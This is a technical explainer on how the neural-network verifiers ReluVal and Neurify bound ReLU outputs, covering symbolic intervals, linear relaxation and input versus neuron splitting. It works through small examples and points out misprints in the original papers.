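# From ReluVal to Neurify: replacing input bisection with the splitting of chosen ReLUs

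## The verification problem and how ReluVal splits inputs

ReluVal and Neurify are programs that take a trained neural network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. They try to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the range, or to find an input for which it does not. The same five researchers at Columbia University wrote both. They presented ReluVal at the USENIX Security conference in August 2018, in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018). By September they had a successor, Neurify, described in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018). When a first attempt at a proof fails, ReluVal cuts the range of inputs in half and tries each half separately, whereas Neurify divides the problem into cases at single neurons inside the network.

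Ordinary testing cannot provide this kind of proof, because a test set contains a few thousand inputs and a network with continuous inputs accepts infinitely many. A network that does well on the test set may still fail on rare inputs outside it, and an attacker can search for those inputs. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image often make a network mislabel it.

### What a verifier has to establish

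A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result z, called the pre-activation, through an activation function. ReluVal and Neurify both analyze networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines the verification problem as determining whether x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y, where f is a network, X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. A claim of this form is a safety property. Most of the properties used to compare ReluVal and Neurify come from two benchmarks.

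ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made up of 45 small networks. Each network has five inputs (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A typical property requires this to be "strong right" whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

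MNIST is a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, which a network has to sort into ten classes. The property usually checked is robustness. X contains every image that differs from a given one by at most a radius ε in any pixel, and under Y the label must stay the same. The Columbia group tested ReluVal on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs and an accuracy of 98.28%.

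A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Soundness is the minimum requirement, since a proof from an unsound verifier is of little use. Completeness is harder to achieve because each ReLU has two linear pieces, so 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of pieces, too many to check one at a time. The general problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve many other hard search problems quickly.

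A verifier can instead compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may also contain other points. If this set fits inside Y, the property holds. If it doesn't, the check is inconclusive, because the points outside Y may be ones the network never outputs.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

The fastest way to get such a set is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of numbers. If a lies in [0, 1] and b in [2, 3], then b − a lies between 2 − 1 and 3 − 0, so in [1, 3]. A network needs only two such rules. For a weighted sum, the lower bound combines the lower ends of the inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of those with negative weights, and the upper bound does the reverse. For a ReLU, the range [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. One pass through the layers gives an output range.

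That range always contains the true one. Under both rules, shrinking the input interval never gives an output interval that extends outside the original one, and the same holds for any chain of such rules. A single input x is an interval of width zero, for which the arithmetic returns exactly f(x). Since x lies in the region, f(x) must lie in the range computed for the whole region.

Interval arithmetic overestimates output ranges because it doesn't track which inputs produce which values. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network in which one neuron computes 2x, another computes −x, and the output adds them. For x in [0, 1] the output is just x, so the true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], which is three times as wide. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second at once. Interval analysts call this the dependency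 problem, and it gets worse with every layer because all the neurons in a network depend on the same inputs.

Their second example is closer to a real property. A toy steering network takes a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5]. Its two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property requires the output to be at most 20. Interval arithmetic bounds the hidden neurons by [11, 27] and [5, 11] and therefore the output by [0, 22], so the proof fails. But the output can't reach 22, because that would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron and x = 4 and y = 1 in the second.

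### Symbolic intervals and the main loop

ReluVal's first remedy is to propagate formulas instead of numbers for as long as it can. Each neuron gets a symbolic interval, a pair of linear functions of the network's inputs that bound the neuron's value from below and above. In the steering example, both hidden neurons are positive throughout the region, so their ReLUs leave the formulas unchanged. The output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, whose range on the region is [6, 16]. This range is exact and immediately proves the property.

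ReluVal handles weighted sums by interval arithmetic. It multiplies each upper and lower function by the weight, then adds the results to the new upper and lower functions respectively, swapping the two if the weight is negative. ReluVal loses formulas only at the ReLUs. There it computes the smallest and largest values that the two functions take on the region, which is easy for a linear function on a box, and applies the following rules. The last column matters later, when ReluVal decides which input interval to halve.

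| Pre-activation on the region | Lower function after the ReLU | Upper function after the ReLU | Slope of the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | kept | kept | [1, 1] |
| Never positive | 0 | 0 | [0, 0] |
| Sign uncertain | 0 | its largest value, as a constant | [0, 1] |

Replacing a function by a constant is called concretization, and it removes the dependence on the inputs. In the uncertain case, ReluVal keeps the upper function if it never drops below zero on the region, because it is then still a valid bound on the ReLU's output. Liu and colleagues explain this exception more clearly than the original paper does.

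A small network shows how this loosens the bounds. It has one input x in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons with pre-activations x and x + 1, and an output equal to the first ReLU minus the second. The second pre-activation is never negative, so that neuron keeps its formula. The first has an uncertain sign, so its symbolic interval becomes the constants 0 and 1. The output then lies between −x − 1 and −x, which gives [−2, 1]. The true range is [−1, 0], so one uncertain ReLU is enough to bring back the dependency problem.

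Now cut the region at zero. On [−1, 0] the first neuron is never positive, its ReLU returns 0, and the output is −x − 1, with range [−1, 0]. On [0, 1] it is never negative, its ReLU returns x, and the output is −1 everywhere. The two halves together give [−1, 0], exactly right. Smaller regions leave fewer ReLUs uncertain, and this is why ReluVal's second remedy, input bisection, works so well with its first. The whole procedure runs as a loop:

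1. Pass symbolic intervals through the network and compute the output range for the current box of inputs.
2. If the range satisfies the property, the box is safe and needs no more work.
3. If not, run the real network on a sample point, by default the middle of the box. If the output violates the property, report that input as a counterexample.
4. If the sample is harmless, halve the range of one input and start again on both halves.

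The boxes form a binary tree. ReluVal proves a property on the original region once every branch ends in a safe box. If the search reaches a preset limit first, it reports a timeout. Step 3 evaluates the actual network, so ReluVal's counterexamples are real, and an overestimated range can delay an answer but not make it wrong.

By default, ReluVal stops at the first counterexample, but it can also continue and map the safe and unsafe parts of a region. In one ACAS Xu test, the researchers fixed four inputs, varied the distance from 400 to 10,000, and checked whether the network always advises "strong right". Although only one input varied, ReluVal split the range into 262,144 (2¹⁸) pieces. It proved 163,915 of them safe and found that violations begin at a distance of 6,402.36.

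Because the boxes are independent of each other, ReluVal can check them on separate processor cores. The tree is usually lopsided, however, so the group had to write a scheme that moves work from the deep branches to idle cores. Rounding can also make a computed range miss values the network can produce. Suppose a neuron's output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. At seven decimal places both ends become 0, and if the next weight is 1,000, the computed range is [0, 0] instead of [0.00001, 0.00002]. ReluVal therefore rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up at each step. Wang and colleagues found that rounding errors had caused some of the violations reported by Reluplex, an earlier verifier that adapts the simplex method of linear programming to ReLU networks.

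### Choosing which input to halve

Halving the wrong input wastes a level of the tree. In the steering example, suppose ReluVal used only plain interval arithmetic. Halving the angle y gives the output intervals [2, 16] and [6, 20], whose union [2, 20] proves the property. Halving the distance x instead gives [1, 20] and [2, 21], and the proof still fails.

ReluVal looks for the input with the most influence on the output, and estimates influence with a backward pass. The pass starts from the weights of the last layer and works towards the inputs, multiplying by the slope interval from the table above at each ReLU and by the weights at each layer. A settled ReLU has a slope of exactly 0 or 1, while an uncertain one could have either, so its interval is [0, 1]. The pass produces a gradient interval for each input, which contains every slope of the output with respect to that input anywhere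 in the box.

A steep slope matters little if the input barely varies, so the score combines slope with width. For an input j,

smear(j) = (largest absolute value in the gradient interval of j) × (width of the range of j),

and ReluVal halves the input with the highest score. In the steering example the slopes are exactly 1 for the distance and 2 for the angle, the widths are 2 and 4, and the scores are 2 and 8. The rule picks the angle, correctly.

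Unlike this formula, the printed algorithm multiplies the width by the upper end of the gradient interval alone, without taking absolute values. In the one-input network above, the gradient interval is [0, 1] − 1 = [−1, 0], so the formula gives the input a score of 1 × 2 = 2, while the printed algorithm gives it 0 × 2 = 0. With several inputs, such a rule would overlook one that strongly decreases the output. Proofs would stay valid, since any order of halving is sound, but the search could take longer. Liu and colleagues use absolute values in their restatement, and for networks with several outputs they add the scores, whereas the ReluVal paper takes the largest.

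The smear score is much older than neural network verification. The Columbia group took it from interval methods for solving equations, citing a 1990 software package, and it remains a standard choice in that field. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) presents it alongside the simpler rule of halving the widest range. *Sensitivity-based Heuristic for Guaranteed Global Optimization with Nonlinear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) illustrates a known weakness with the function a²b³, where b generally scores higher than a, so a solver keeps halving the range of b until it is narrower than the required accuracy. The paper still recommends the rule as very often the most efficient.

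ReluVal also uses the gradient interval to avoid some splits. If the slope with respect to an input never changes sign in the box, the output only rises or only falls as that input increases, so its extremes lie at the two ends of the input's range. ReluVal then replaces the range with its two end values and never needs to halve it. In the one-input network, the gradient interval [−1, 0] contains no positive slope, so evaluating the network at x = −1 and x = 1, which gives 0 and −1, is enough to find the exact output range without a split. This works for properties that limit a single output. If a property compares two outputs, the slope of their difference must keep its sign. *Some algorithms arising in the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, on the computer-assisted proof about the densest packing of spheres, describes an earlier use of this shortcut to speed up a search over small boxes.

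Of these refinements, symbolic intervals helped most in the group's own measurements, cutting the average depth of the tree by 49% and the running time by up to 99.99% compared with plain interval arithmetic. Choosing inputs by influence rather than in a fixed sequence reduced the average depth by only 11% but the time by up to 96%. A small reduction in depth can save a lot of time because each level can double the number of boxes. In a tree 40 levels deep, 11% is more than four levels, or roughly a factor of twenty in the number of boxes. The monotonicity shortcut hardly changed the depth but cut the time by 17%.

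### The convergence bound and its price

Halving does work in the end, and Wang and colleagues give a rate. Write w for the width of an interval, or of a box's widest side. Plain interval arithmetic on a network is Lipschitz continuous, which here means that some constant L satisfies

w(F(X)) ≤ L · w(X)

for every box X in the region, where F(X) is the computed output range. The constant comes from the weights. A ReLU never widens an interval, and a weighted sum widens it at most by the sum of its absolute weights, so multiplying the largest such sum in each layer gives a valid L. Now divide the range of every input into N equal pieces, compute an output range for each small box, and take the union. The excess of its width over the width of the true range is at most

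2L · w(X) / N.

The bound goes to zero as N grows. It applies to symbolic intervals as well, since they always lie inside the plain ones.

Brucker and Stell (2025), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, have proved a bound of this form in Isabelle/HOL, a system in which a computer checks each step. Their theorem covers functions of one real variable, where N pieces cover the interval. With more inputs, the formula in the ReluVal paper, read literally, can miss some of the function's outputs. The printed union runs over only N boxes. The first box combines the first piece of every input, the second combines the second piece of every input, and so on. These boxes lie along the diagonal of the input region and leave out the rest. For two inputs and N = 2, they are two of the four quarters. If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the function x − y has the range [−1, 1], but each diagonal quarter gives [−½,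 ½], and so does their union.

This slip in the notation does not affect the program, which keeps both halves of every box it cuts, but it does affect what the bound means. Covering a region with d inputs takes Nᵈ boxes, so "linear convergence" is true in N but badly misleading about the amount of work. Making the guaranteed error ten times smaller requires a tenfold increase in N, which multiplies the number of boxes by 10 for one input, by 100,000 for five, and by 10⁷⁸⁴ for the pixels of an MNIST image.

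The bound only partly settles whether ReluVal is complete. If a property holds with some margin, the shrinking error eventually falls below that margin, and ReluVal will find the proof given enough time. But if the true maximum equals the limit, the computed maximum can keep approaching it without ever reaching it.

In practice ReluVal does far better than uniform division, because it halves only the highest-scoring inputs, and only in regions where a proof is still missing. The input dimension still limits this approach. Halving each input once produces 2⁵ = 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which is a trivial amount of work, but 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for an MNIST image.

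Halving the ranges of just a few pixels doesn't help much either. If all inputs contribute equally to the width of a neuron's pre-activation interval, halving one of five inputs narrows that width by a tenth, but halving one of 784 narrows it by less than a thousandth. Each halving still doubles the number of boxes. ReluVal did prove many MNIST images robust at the smallest radii, where the bounds are fairly tight before any splitting. At larger radii it depends on a search that is hopeless with this many inputs. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the efficiency of input bisection, which their earlier system relied on, "decreases drastically" as the number of input dimensions grows.

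## Neurify's linear bounds and what is proved about them

For a network with hundreds of inputs, a verifier needs tight bounds before it splits anything. Neurify gets them by changing the step of ReluVal's forward pass that handles ReLUs whose pre-activation can take either sign. Wang and colleagues call these ReLUs overestimated nodes, because any pair of linear bounds on their output also allows values the neuron cannot produce. Later papers mostly call them unstable ReLUs. Where ReluVal falls back on constants, Neurify bounds the output with two sloping lines, a method Wang and colleagues named symbolic linear relaxation.

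### Deriving the two lines

Let l and u be the smallest and largest values of the pre-activation z, with l < 0 < u. Over this range the graph of the ReLU is flat at height 0 until z = 0 and then climbs to height u at z = u. The straight line between its two ends has slope u/(u − l). Because the graph bends upwards, it lies on or below this line, which gives the upper bound

ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

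For the lower bound, slide the same line down until it touches the graph only at the corner, z = 0:

ReLU(z) ≥ u/(u − l) · z.

The slope is between 0 and 1, so this line runs below z where z is positive and below 0 where z is negative.

Both bounds are linear in the network's inputs because z is, so later layers can still cancel terms against them. The one-input network from the previous section, whose output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) for x in [−1, 1], shows the effect. For the first neuron, l = −1 and u = 1, so the slope is ½ and ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + ½. The other neuron's input is never negative, so its output is exactly x + 1. The network's output therefore lies between −x/2 − 1 and −x/2 − ½, which gives the range [−1.5, 0] without any splits. The true range is [−1, 0], so the upper end is exact. ReluVal's constants gave [−2, 1].

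A poster on Neurify by Wang and colleagues uses a network with two inputs, x and y, in [0, 1], the output ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y), and the property that the output is at most 5.5. Only 2x − 3y changes sign, with a range of [−3, 2]. ReluVal would replace its ReLU with the constant 2 and get an upper bound of x + 4y + 2, which reaches 7. Neurify bounds the same ReLU from above by the line 0.4 · (2x − 3y + 3), so the output is at most 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2, which reaches 5.8. The property holds because the true maximum is 5, but Neurify's bound is still 0.3 too high to prove it, so Neurify has to refine the bound.

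### How large the error can be

The two lines are a constant vertical distance of −ul/(u − l) apart. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at the corner, where the ReLU returns 0 and the line has this height. The lower line meets the ReLU at the corner and is furthest from it at both ends of the range, again by −ul/(u − l).

ReluVal's constant bounds, 0 and u, can each be wrong by as much as u. The upper bound has this error whenever z is negative, and the lower bound has it at z = u. Neurify's largest error is −l/(u − l) times ReluVal's, and this factor is the share of the pre-activation's range that lies below zero. For a neuron with range [−1, 9], the largest error drops from 9 to 0.9. With [−5, 5] it halves. With [−9, 1] it only drops from 1 to 0.9, so by this measure the new rule helps little when most of a neuron's range is negative.

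Wang and colleagues give two more reasons for the improvement. First, the lines preserve part of the dependence on the inputs, as in the examples above. Second, they say the final output error is "exponential to" the error created at each node, so reducing error in early layers matters more. They cite a section of their supplement as proof, but the results there concern the error at a single neuron, not how it accumulates. "Exponential to" is also inaccurate. An early error is multiplied by the weights of all the later layers, so its effect on the output can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but that effect is roughly proportional to the size of the early error. The group's measurements are better evidence for the improvement. On average, the relaxation removed 59.64% more overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals.

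### Neurons in deeper layers

As long as the input to every earlier ReLU has a definite sign, a neuron's lower and upper functions both equal its exact formula. A network with no overestimated nodes in a region therefore gets exact bounds. After the first overestimated node, the two functions can differ, as x/2 and x/2 + ½ do above, so each has its own range, [l_low, u_low] for the lower function and [l_up, u_up] for the upper.

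A ReLU never decreases as its input grows. Its output is therefore at least the ReLU of the lower function and at most the ReLU of the upper function, and Neurify can relax these two separately. It needs a line below the one and a line above the other:

- lower line: u_low/(u_low − l_low) · (lower function),
- upper line: u_up/(u_up − l_up) · (upper function − l_up).

Neurify needs a line only for a function that changes sign. For an overestimated node, l_low is negative and u_up is positive. There are then four cases, depending on whether the lower function ever becomes positive and whether the upper function ever becomes negative.

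| Lower function | Upper function | New lower function | New upper function |
|---|---|---|---|
| never positive (u_low ≤ 0) | changes sign (l_up < 0) | 0 | upper line |
| never positive (u_low ≤ 0) | never negative (l_up ≥ 0) | 0 | kept |
| changes sign (u_low > 0) | changes sign (l_up < 0) | lower line | upper line |
| changes sign (u_low > 0) | never negative (l_up ≥ 0) | lower line | kept |

Suppose a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation ReLU(x) − ¼, with x in [−1, 1]. Its lower function is x/2 − ¼, with range [−¾, ¼], and its upper function is x/2 + ¼, with range [−¼, ¾]. Both change sign, so each is relaxed with its own line. The line applied to the lower function has slope ¼ and the line applied to the upper function has slope ¾, so the neuron's output lies between x/8 − 1/16 and 3x/8 + 3/8. These two bounds are no longer parallel.

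Neurify could instead have used one common range, from l_low to u_up, for both functions. Wang and colleagues reject this as looser, and in the example it would double the largest error from 3/16 to 3/8. The common range never gives a better upper line than Neurify's, but it sometimes gives a better lower line. With the common slope of ½, the lower line becomes x/4 − 1/8, which equals 1/8 at x = 1, while Neurify's lower line only reaches 1/16 there.

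The supplement to the Neurify paper lists the right four pairs of bounds but prints the wrong conditions for three of them. It swaps the conditions for "0 and kept" and "lower line and upper line", and repeats one of them beside "lower line and kept". The correct condition for that last pair, a lower function that changes sign with an upper function that is never negative, is missing. A program written from the printed conditions could keep the upper function x/2 + ¼ for the second-layer neuron above. At x = −1 that function equals −¼, which cannot be an upper bound on a ReLU's output.

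It is clearly a misprint, because the text below the list describes using two sloping lines when both functions span zero. Wang and colleagues neither repeat nor correct the error in the main text in the conference proceedings, where they give only the formulas for the two lines and leave the details to the supplement. Liu and colleagues avoid it in their restatement by giving a separate rule for each function: one that is never negative stays as it is, one that is never positive becomes 0, and one that changes sign is replaced by its line.

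### In what sense the relaxation is tightest

In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues call the relaxation "the tightest achievable". They prove this for one criterion, showing that no other line has a smaller maximum vertical error. Their proof is short, and a slightly simpler version follows in full.

Any upper line must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. Neurify's line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), so every other valid line is at least as high at z = 0. The ReLU is 0 there, so the error of any upper line is at least −ul/(u − l).

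Any lower line with a smaller largest error than Neurify's would have to lie above Neurify's line at both ends of the range, and hence also at z = 0. But Neurify's line meets the ReLU at z = 0, so the other line would lie above the ReLU there and would not be a lower bound.

The same reasoning shows that the two lines are the only ones with this property. However, the result covers only the relaxation step. According to the paper, the lines minimize the maximum distance from the "actual output", but the proof measures the distance from the ReLU of the lower function and the ReLU of the upper function. In deeper layers, those functions already contain errors from earlier neurons. For the second-layer neuron above, the formula gives a maximum upper error of 3/16, but at x = ¼ the neuron's true output is 0 and its upper bound is 15/32, an error two and a half times as large.

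Other lines can be better under a different criterion. A natural one is the area between the lower and upper bounds on the graph, which reflects the average gap rather than the largest one. For Neurify's pair the area is −ul. If the upper line stays the same and the lower line becomes a · z, which is a valid lower bound for every slope a between 0 and 1, the area changes linearly with a, so it is smallest at a = 0 or a = 1. Neurify's slope lies strictly between these values, so it can only tie for the smallest area, which happens when u = −l.

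The difference is considerable for lopsided neurons. These are the figures for a pre-activation range of [−1, 9]:

| Bounds on the ReLU's output | Largest lower error | Largest upper error | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants 0 and 9 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| Neurify's two lines | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Lower line z, Neurify's upper line | 1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Both lower lines 0 and z, Neurify's upper line | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

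Letting the largest lower error rise from 0.9 to 1 nearly halves the area. But if the two lines must be parallel, Neurify's pair has the smallest area, because the area is then the gap between them times the width of the range.

### Where constants do better

Neurify's lower line drops below zero for negative z, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. Converting the bounds on a single neuron's output directly to constants gives the range [ul/(u − l), u], which is wider than ReluVal's [0, u], so the advantage of the lines comes entirely from cancellation in later layers. Liu and colleagues call the relaxed set tighter but note that it is not a subset of ReluVal's, because its lower function can be negative.

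A small network shows what happens when little cancels. Let x and y lie in [−1, 1] and let

f = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y).

Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. With constants, each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so f lies in [0, 4]. With Neurify's lines the slope is ½, and each ReLU lies between half its pre-activation and that half plus 1. Adding up, y cancels:

x ≤ f ≤ x + 2.

Since x goes from −1 to 1, this gives the range [−1, 3]. The true range is [0, 2]. f cannot exceed 2 because it equals 2x if both pre-activations are positive, x + |y| if only one is, and 0 if neither is.

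Both methods produce a range of width 4, twice the true width. Neurify's upper bound is better by 1 and its lower bound is worse by 1. On the first pass, only Neurify can prove that f never exceeds 3.5. Only ReluVal can prove that f is never below −0.5, although this follows directly from f being a sum of two ReLUs. Both ranges are valid, so a verifier that computed both could intersect them and use [0, 3].

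Neurify's lower function can loosen the output's upper bound as well as its lower bound, because a neuron with a negative weight contributes its lower function to the upper bound. For the output −ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], ReluVal's upper bound is 0, which is exact, while Neurify's is ½.

The negative values can also make a later ReLU look uncertain when it is not. Suppose a second-layer neuron's pre-activation is ReLU(x). ReluVal's constants show that this is never negative. Neurify's lower function for it is x/2, which goes down to −½, so Neurify counts the neuron as an overestimated node and relaxes it needlessly.

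No fixed lower slope avoids all of these problems. With slope a, the lower bound on f is −2a, so a = 0 is best and gives the exact value 0. For the one-input network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), the lower bound is a − 2, so a = 1 is best and gives the exact value −1. Neurify uses a = ½ in both networks, which is not optimal for either. Some later verifiers make the lower slope adjustable because the slope that minimizes the error at a neuron may not be the most helpful for proving a given property.

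### Ehlers's triangle, Fast-Lin and DeepZ

Rüdiger Ehlers had already used Neurify's upper line in 2017, together with 0 and z as lower bounds on the ReLU's output. These three constraints enclose a triangle with corners at the two ends of the ReLU's graph and at its bend. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, so no set of linear constraints on z and the output alone can be tighter. Its area is −ul/2, half the area between Neurify's lines.

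Neurify's lower line is a weighted average of Ehlers's two lower bounds, with weight u/(u − l) on z and the rest on 0. Averaging loses information but greatly reduces the computation, because one forward pass through the layers is enough when each neuron has a single lower function and a single upper function. If the verifier kept both lower bounds, it would have no single function to pass on, so it would have to give every neuron its own variable and solve a linear program, that is, optimize a linear function under linear constraints.

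The size of the triangle also depends on how tight l and u are. Wang and colleagues point out that Ehlers computed them by plain interval arithmetic, which made the triangles large, and that his method had no efficient way to refine them. Neurify computes l and u from its symbolic bounds.

Several groups arrived at the pair of parallel lines at about the same time. Wang and colleagues cite Fast-Lin, a verifier by Weng and others, as concurrent work with a similar relaxation. Fast-Lin combines its bounds with a binary search to find a radius within which a network is guaranteed to be robust, whereas Neurify takes the radius as given and searches for a proof or a counterexample. In 2020, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, by Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, listed Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify and a method by Wong and Kolter as using the same pair. Liu and colleagues call Neurify's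 rule a triangle relaxation, but their formulas for it use the two lines that they elsewhere call "parallel relaxation" and attribute to Fast-Lin.

The match is exact only up to the first layer with overestimated nodes. In deeper layers, Neurify computes separate slopes for the lower and upper functions, while Fast-Lin and DeepZ use one slope per neuron. Unlike Neurify, DeepZ represents a ReLU's output by one linear formula halfway between the two lines, plus an error term of up to half the gap in either direction. Each neuron has its own error term, which DeepZ carries through the later layers.

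This matters when two later neurons use the same ReLU. Suppose both have the pre-activation ReLU(x) + 1, with x in [−1, 1], and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, and DeepZ computes this exactly because the identical error terms cancel. Neurify gets [−½, ½] because it subtracts the second neuron's upper function from the first's lower function for the lower bound, and the second's lower function from the first's upper function for the upper bound. This is the dependency problem again, with relaxation errors in place of inputs. The Columbia group later released a variant that also tracks these errors.

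Other verifiers kept the upper line and chose the lower line to minimize the area between the two. As Tjandraatmadja and colleagues explain, DeepPoly and CROWN-Ada use 0 as the lower line if −l ≥ u, and z otherwise. The table compares the output ranges that these rules give for three of the networks above.

| Bounds | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y) | ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) |
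|---|---|---|---|
| Constants (ReluVal) | [−2, 1] | [0, 7] | [0, 4] |
| Parallel lines (Neurify, Fast-Lin, DeepZ) | [−1.5, 0] | [0, 5.8] | [−1, 3] |
| Lower line chosen by area (DeepPoly, CROWN-Ada) | [−2, 0] | [0, 5.8] | [0, 3] |
| Ehlers's triangle | [−1, 0] | [0, 5.8] | [0, 3] |
| True range | [−1, 0] | [0, 5] | [0, 2] |

Choosing by area gives tighter bounds than the parallel lines on the last network but looser ones on the first, where u = −l and the rule breaks the tie by choosing 0. The triangle is at least as tight as either in every column because both pairs of lines follow from its constraints. Its upper bounds of 5.8 and 3 are still above the true maxima of 5 and 2. Salman and others showed that fast verifiers of this kind cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle, a limit they called the convex relaxation barrier.

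Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed that the barrier comes from considering only z, and that a relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter if it also uses the ranges of the values that make up z. In the last network, x is at most 1, so ReLU(x + y) is at most 1 + y and ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y. These bounds sum to 2, the true maximum. The triangle relaxation gives a looser bound because it uses only the fact that x + y and x − y lie between −2 and 2. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such bounds, but finding the one that a given point violates most takes only linear time.

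Neurify does not tighten the relaxation in this way. Wang and colleagues distinguish their work from Fast-Lin by writing that they use the relaxation mainly to identify crucial nodes, and then refine those nodes' bounds step by step with a linear solver.

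## Neurify's search: choosing a ReLU, splitting it and solving both cases

When its linear bounds are too loose to prove a property, Neurify picks one overestimated node and splits the problem into two cases. In one, the node's pre-activation is at most zero and the ReLU returns 0; in the other, it is at least zero and the ReLU returns its input. Neither case needs a relaxation at that node, so the bounds on the output usually tighten in both. Wang and colleagues named this directed constraint refinement.

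Splitting ReLUs was not new in 2018. Ehlers's verifier and Reluplex had both done it before ReluVal turned to the inputs, as Henriksen (2019) recounts in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*. Neurify went back to the neurons, with tighter bounds than Ehlers had. Its search is a form of branch and bound, which means that it bounds a problem, splits it if the bound is too loose, and repeats the process on the parts:

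1. Compute symbolic linear bounds for the current region and list the overestimated nodes.
2. Ask a linear solver for an input in the region at which these bounds would allow a violation. If there is none, the region is safe.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on the input that the solver found. If the output violates the property, report a counterexample.
4. If it doesn't, the input is a spurious counterexample, a violation only in the relaxed problem. Take the overestimated node with the largest output gradient, split the region at the point where its pre-activation is zero, and start again on both parts.

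The paper gives the two cases as "at most zero" and "greater than zero". Linear solvers work with non-strict inequalities, so in practice both cases include zero. This is harmless because both pieces of the ReLU output zero there.

Step 3 resembles ReluVal's test of a sample point, but ReluVal by default tests the middle of the box, while Neurify tests a point where its bounds allow the property to be violated. As in ReluVal, the regions form a binary tree, and Neurify searches it depth first. Separate threads, each with its own copy of the solver, can work on separate branches. On 97 properties that Neurify proved, Wang and colleagues found that the running time grew exponentially with the depth of the tree, and they suggest using the depth to estimate how far a run has progressed.

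### What the linear solver checks

Suppose a network should label an image as a 7. Let t_low be the lower function for the score of 7, and let r_up be the upper function for the score of a rival digit. Neurify asks the solver for an input x with

t_low(x) − r_up(x) < 0,

where every pixel stays within ε of its original value and x satisfies one further inequality for each split on the current branch. If no such x exists, the rival can't overtake 7 anywhere in the region. With ten digits there are nine rivals to rule out.

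This is a linear program whose only variables are the network's inputs. Before the first split, the region is a box, and a linear function can be minimized over it without a solver by setting each input to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient. A split adds an inequality that cuts the box at an angle, so Neurify needs the solver after that.

The poster by Wang and colleagues shows one such step for the network ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y), with x and y in [0, 1] and an output limit of 5.5. Neurify's first upper bound, 5.8, is above the limit, so it splits the one overestimated node, 2x − 3y. If 2x − 3y is positive, the output is exactly 3x + y, and the solver finds no violation. The largest value is 11/3, at x = 1 and y = 2/3. Without the new inequality, 3x + y would reach 4 at x = y = 1, which belongs to the other case. The poster omits that case, where the output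 is x + 4y. This is at most 5, so both cases stay below 5.5 and one split completes the proof.

The printed inequality bounds the two scores separately, which can lose precision. Suppose h = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], and the right label scores 2h + 0.1 while its rival scores 2h. The right label's score is always higher by 0.1. But the lower function for its score is x + 0.1 and the upper function for the rival's is x + 1, so their difference is −0.9 and the check fails. A verifier that treats the difference of the scores as the output avoids this loss, because the two terms in h cancel before it applies any bounds.

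Neurify also accepts limits on the total change across all pixels (L1) or on the Euclidean size of the change (L2). An L2 limit is not linear and requires a solver that handles quadratic constraints. An L1 limit fits in a linear program, with one extra variable per pixel that is at least as large as the pixel's change in either direction, and a cap on the sum of these variables, although Wang and colleagues write that it also requires a quadratic solver.

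### Which neuron to split

Neurify ranks the overestimated nodes by the gradient of the output with respect to each node's pre-activation. It computes these gradients with ReluVal's backward pass, stopping at hidden neurons instead of continuing to the inputs. *Debona* (2020), which presents a later verifier built on Neurify's approach, describes the rule the same way.

ReluVal multiplied the gradient by the width of the input's range. Neurify's published rule has no such factor, so it takes no account of how loose a node's relaxation is. Consider the output

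2 · ReLU(p) + ReLU(q),

where p ranges over [−0.1, 0.9] and q over [−5, 5]. The relaxation of the first ReLU can raise the upper bound by at most 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, and that of the second by as much as 2.5. Judged by gradient alone, p comes first because its weight is larger, although q causes nearly all the error.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues multiply the gradient by the width of the neuron's relaxed output range, which gives p a score of just under 2 and q a score of 7.5. They present this as Neurify's rule, though the Neurify paper mentions only the gradient. The correction is sensible, but width is an imperfect measure of error. For example, the pre-activation range [−0.1, 9.9] is wide, yet the two lines are never more than about 0.1 from the ReLU.

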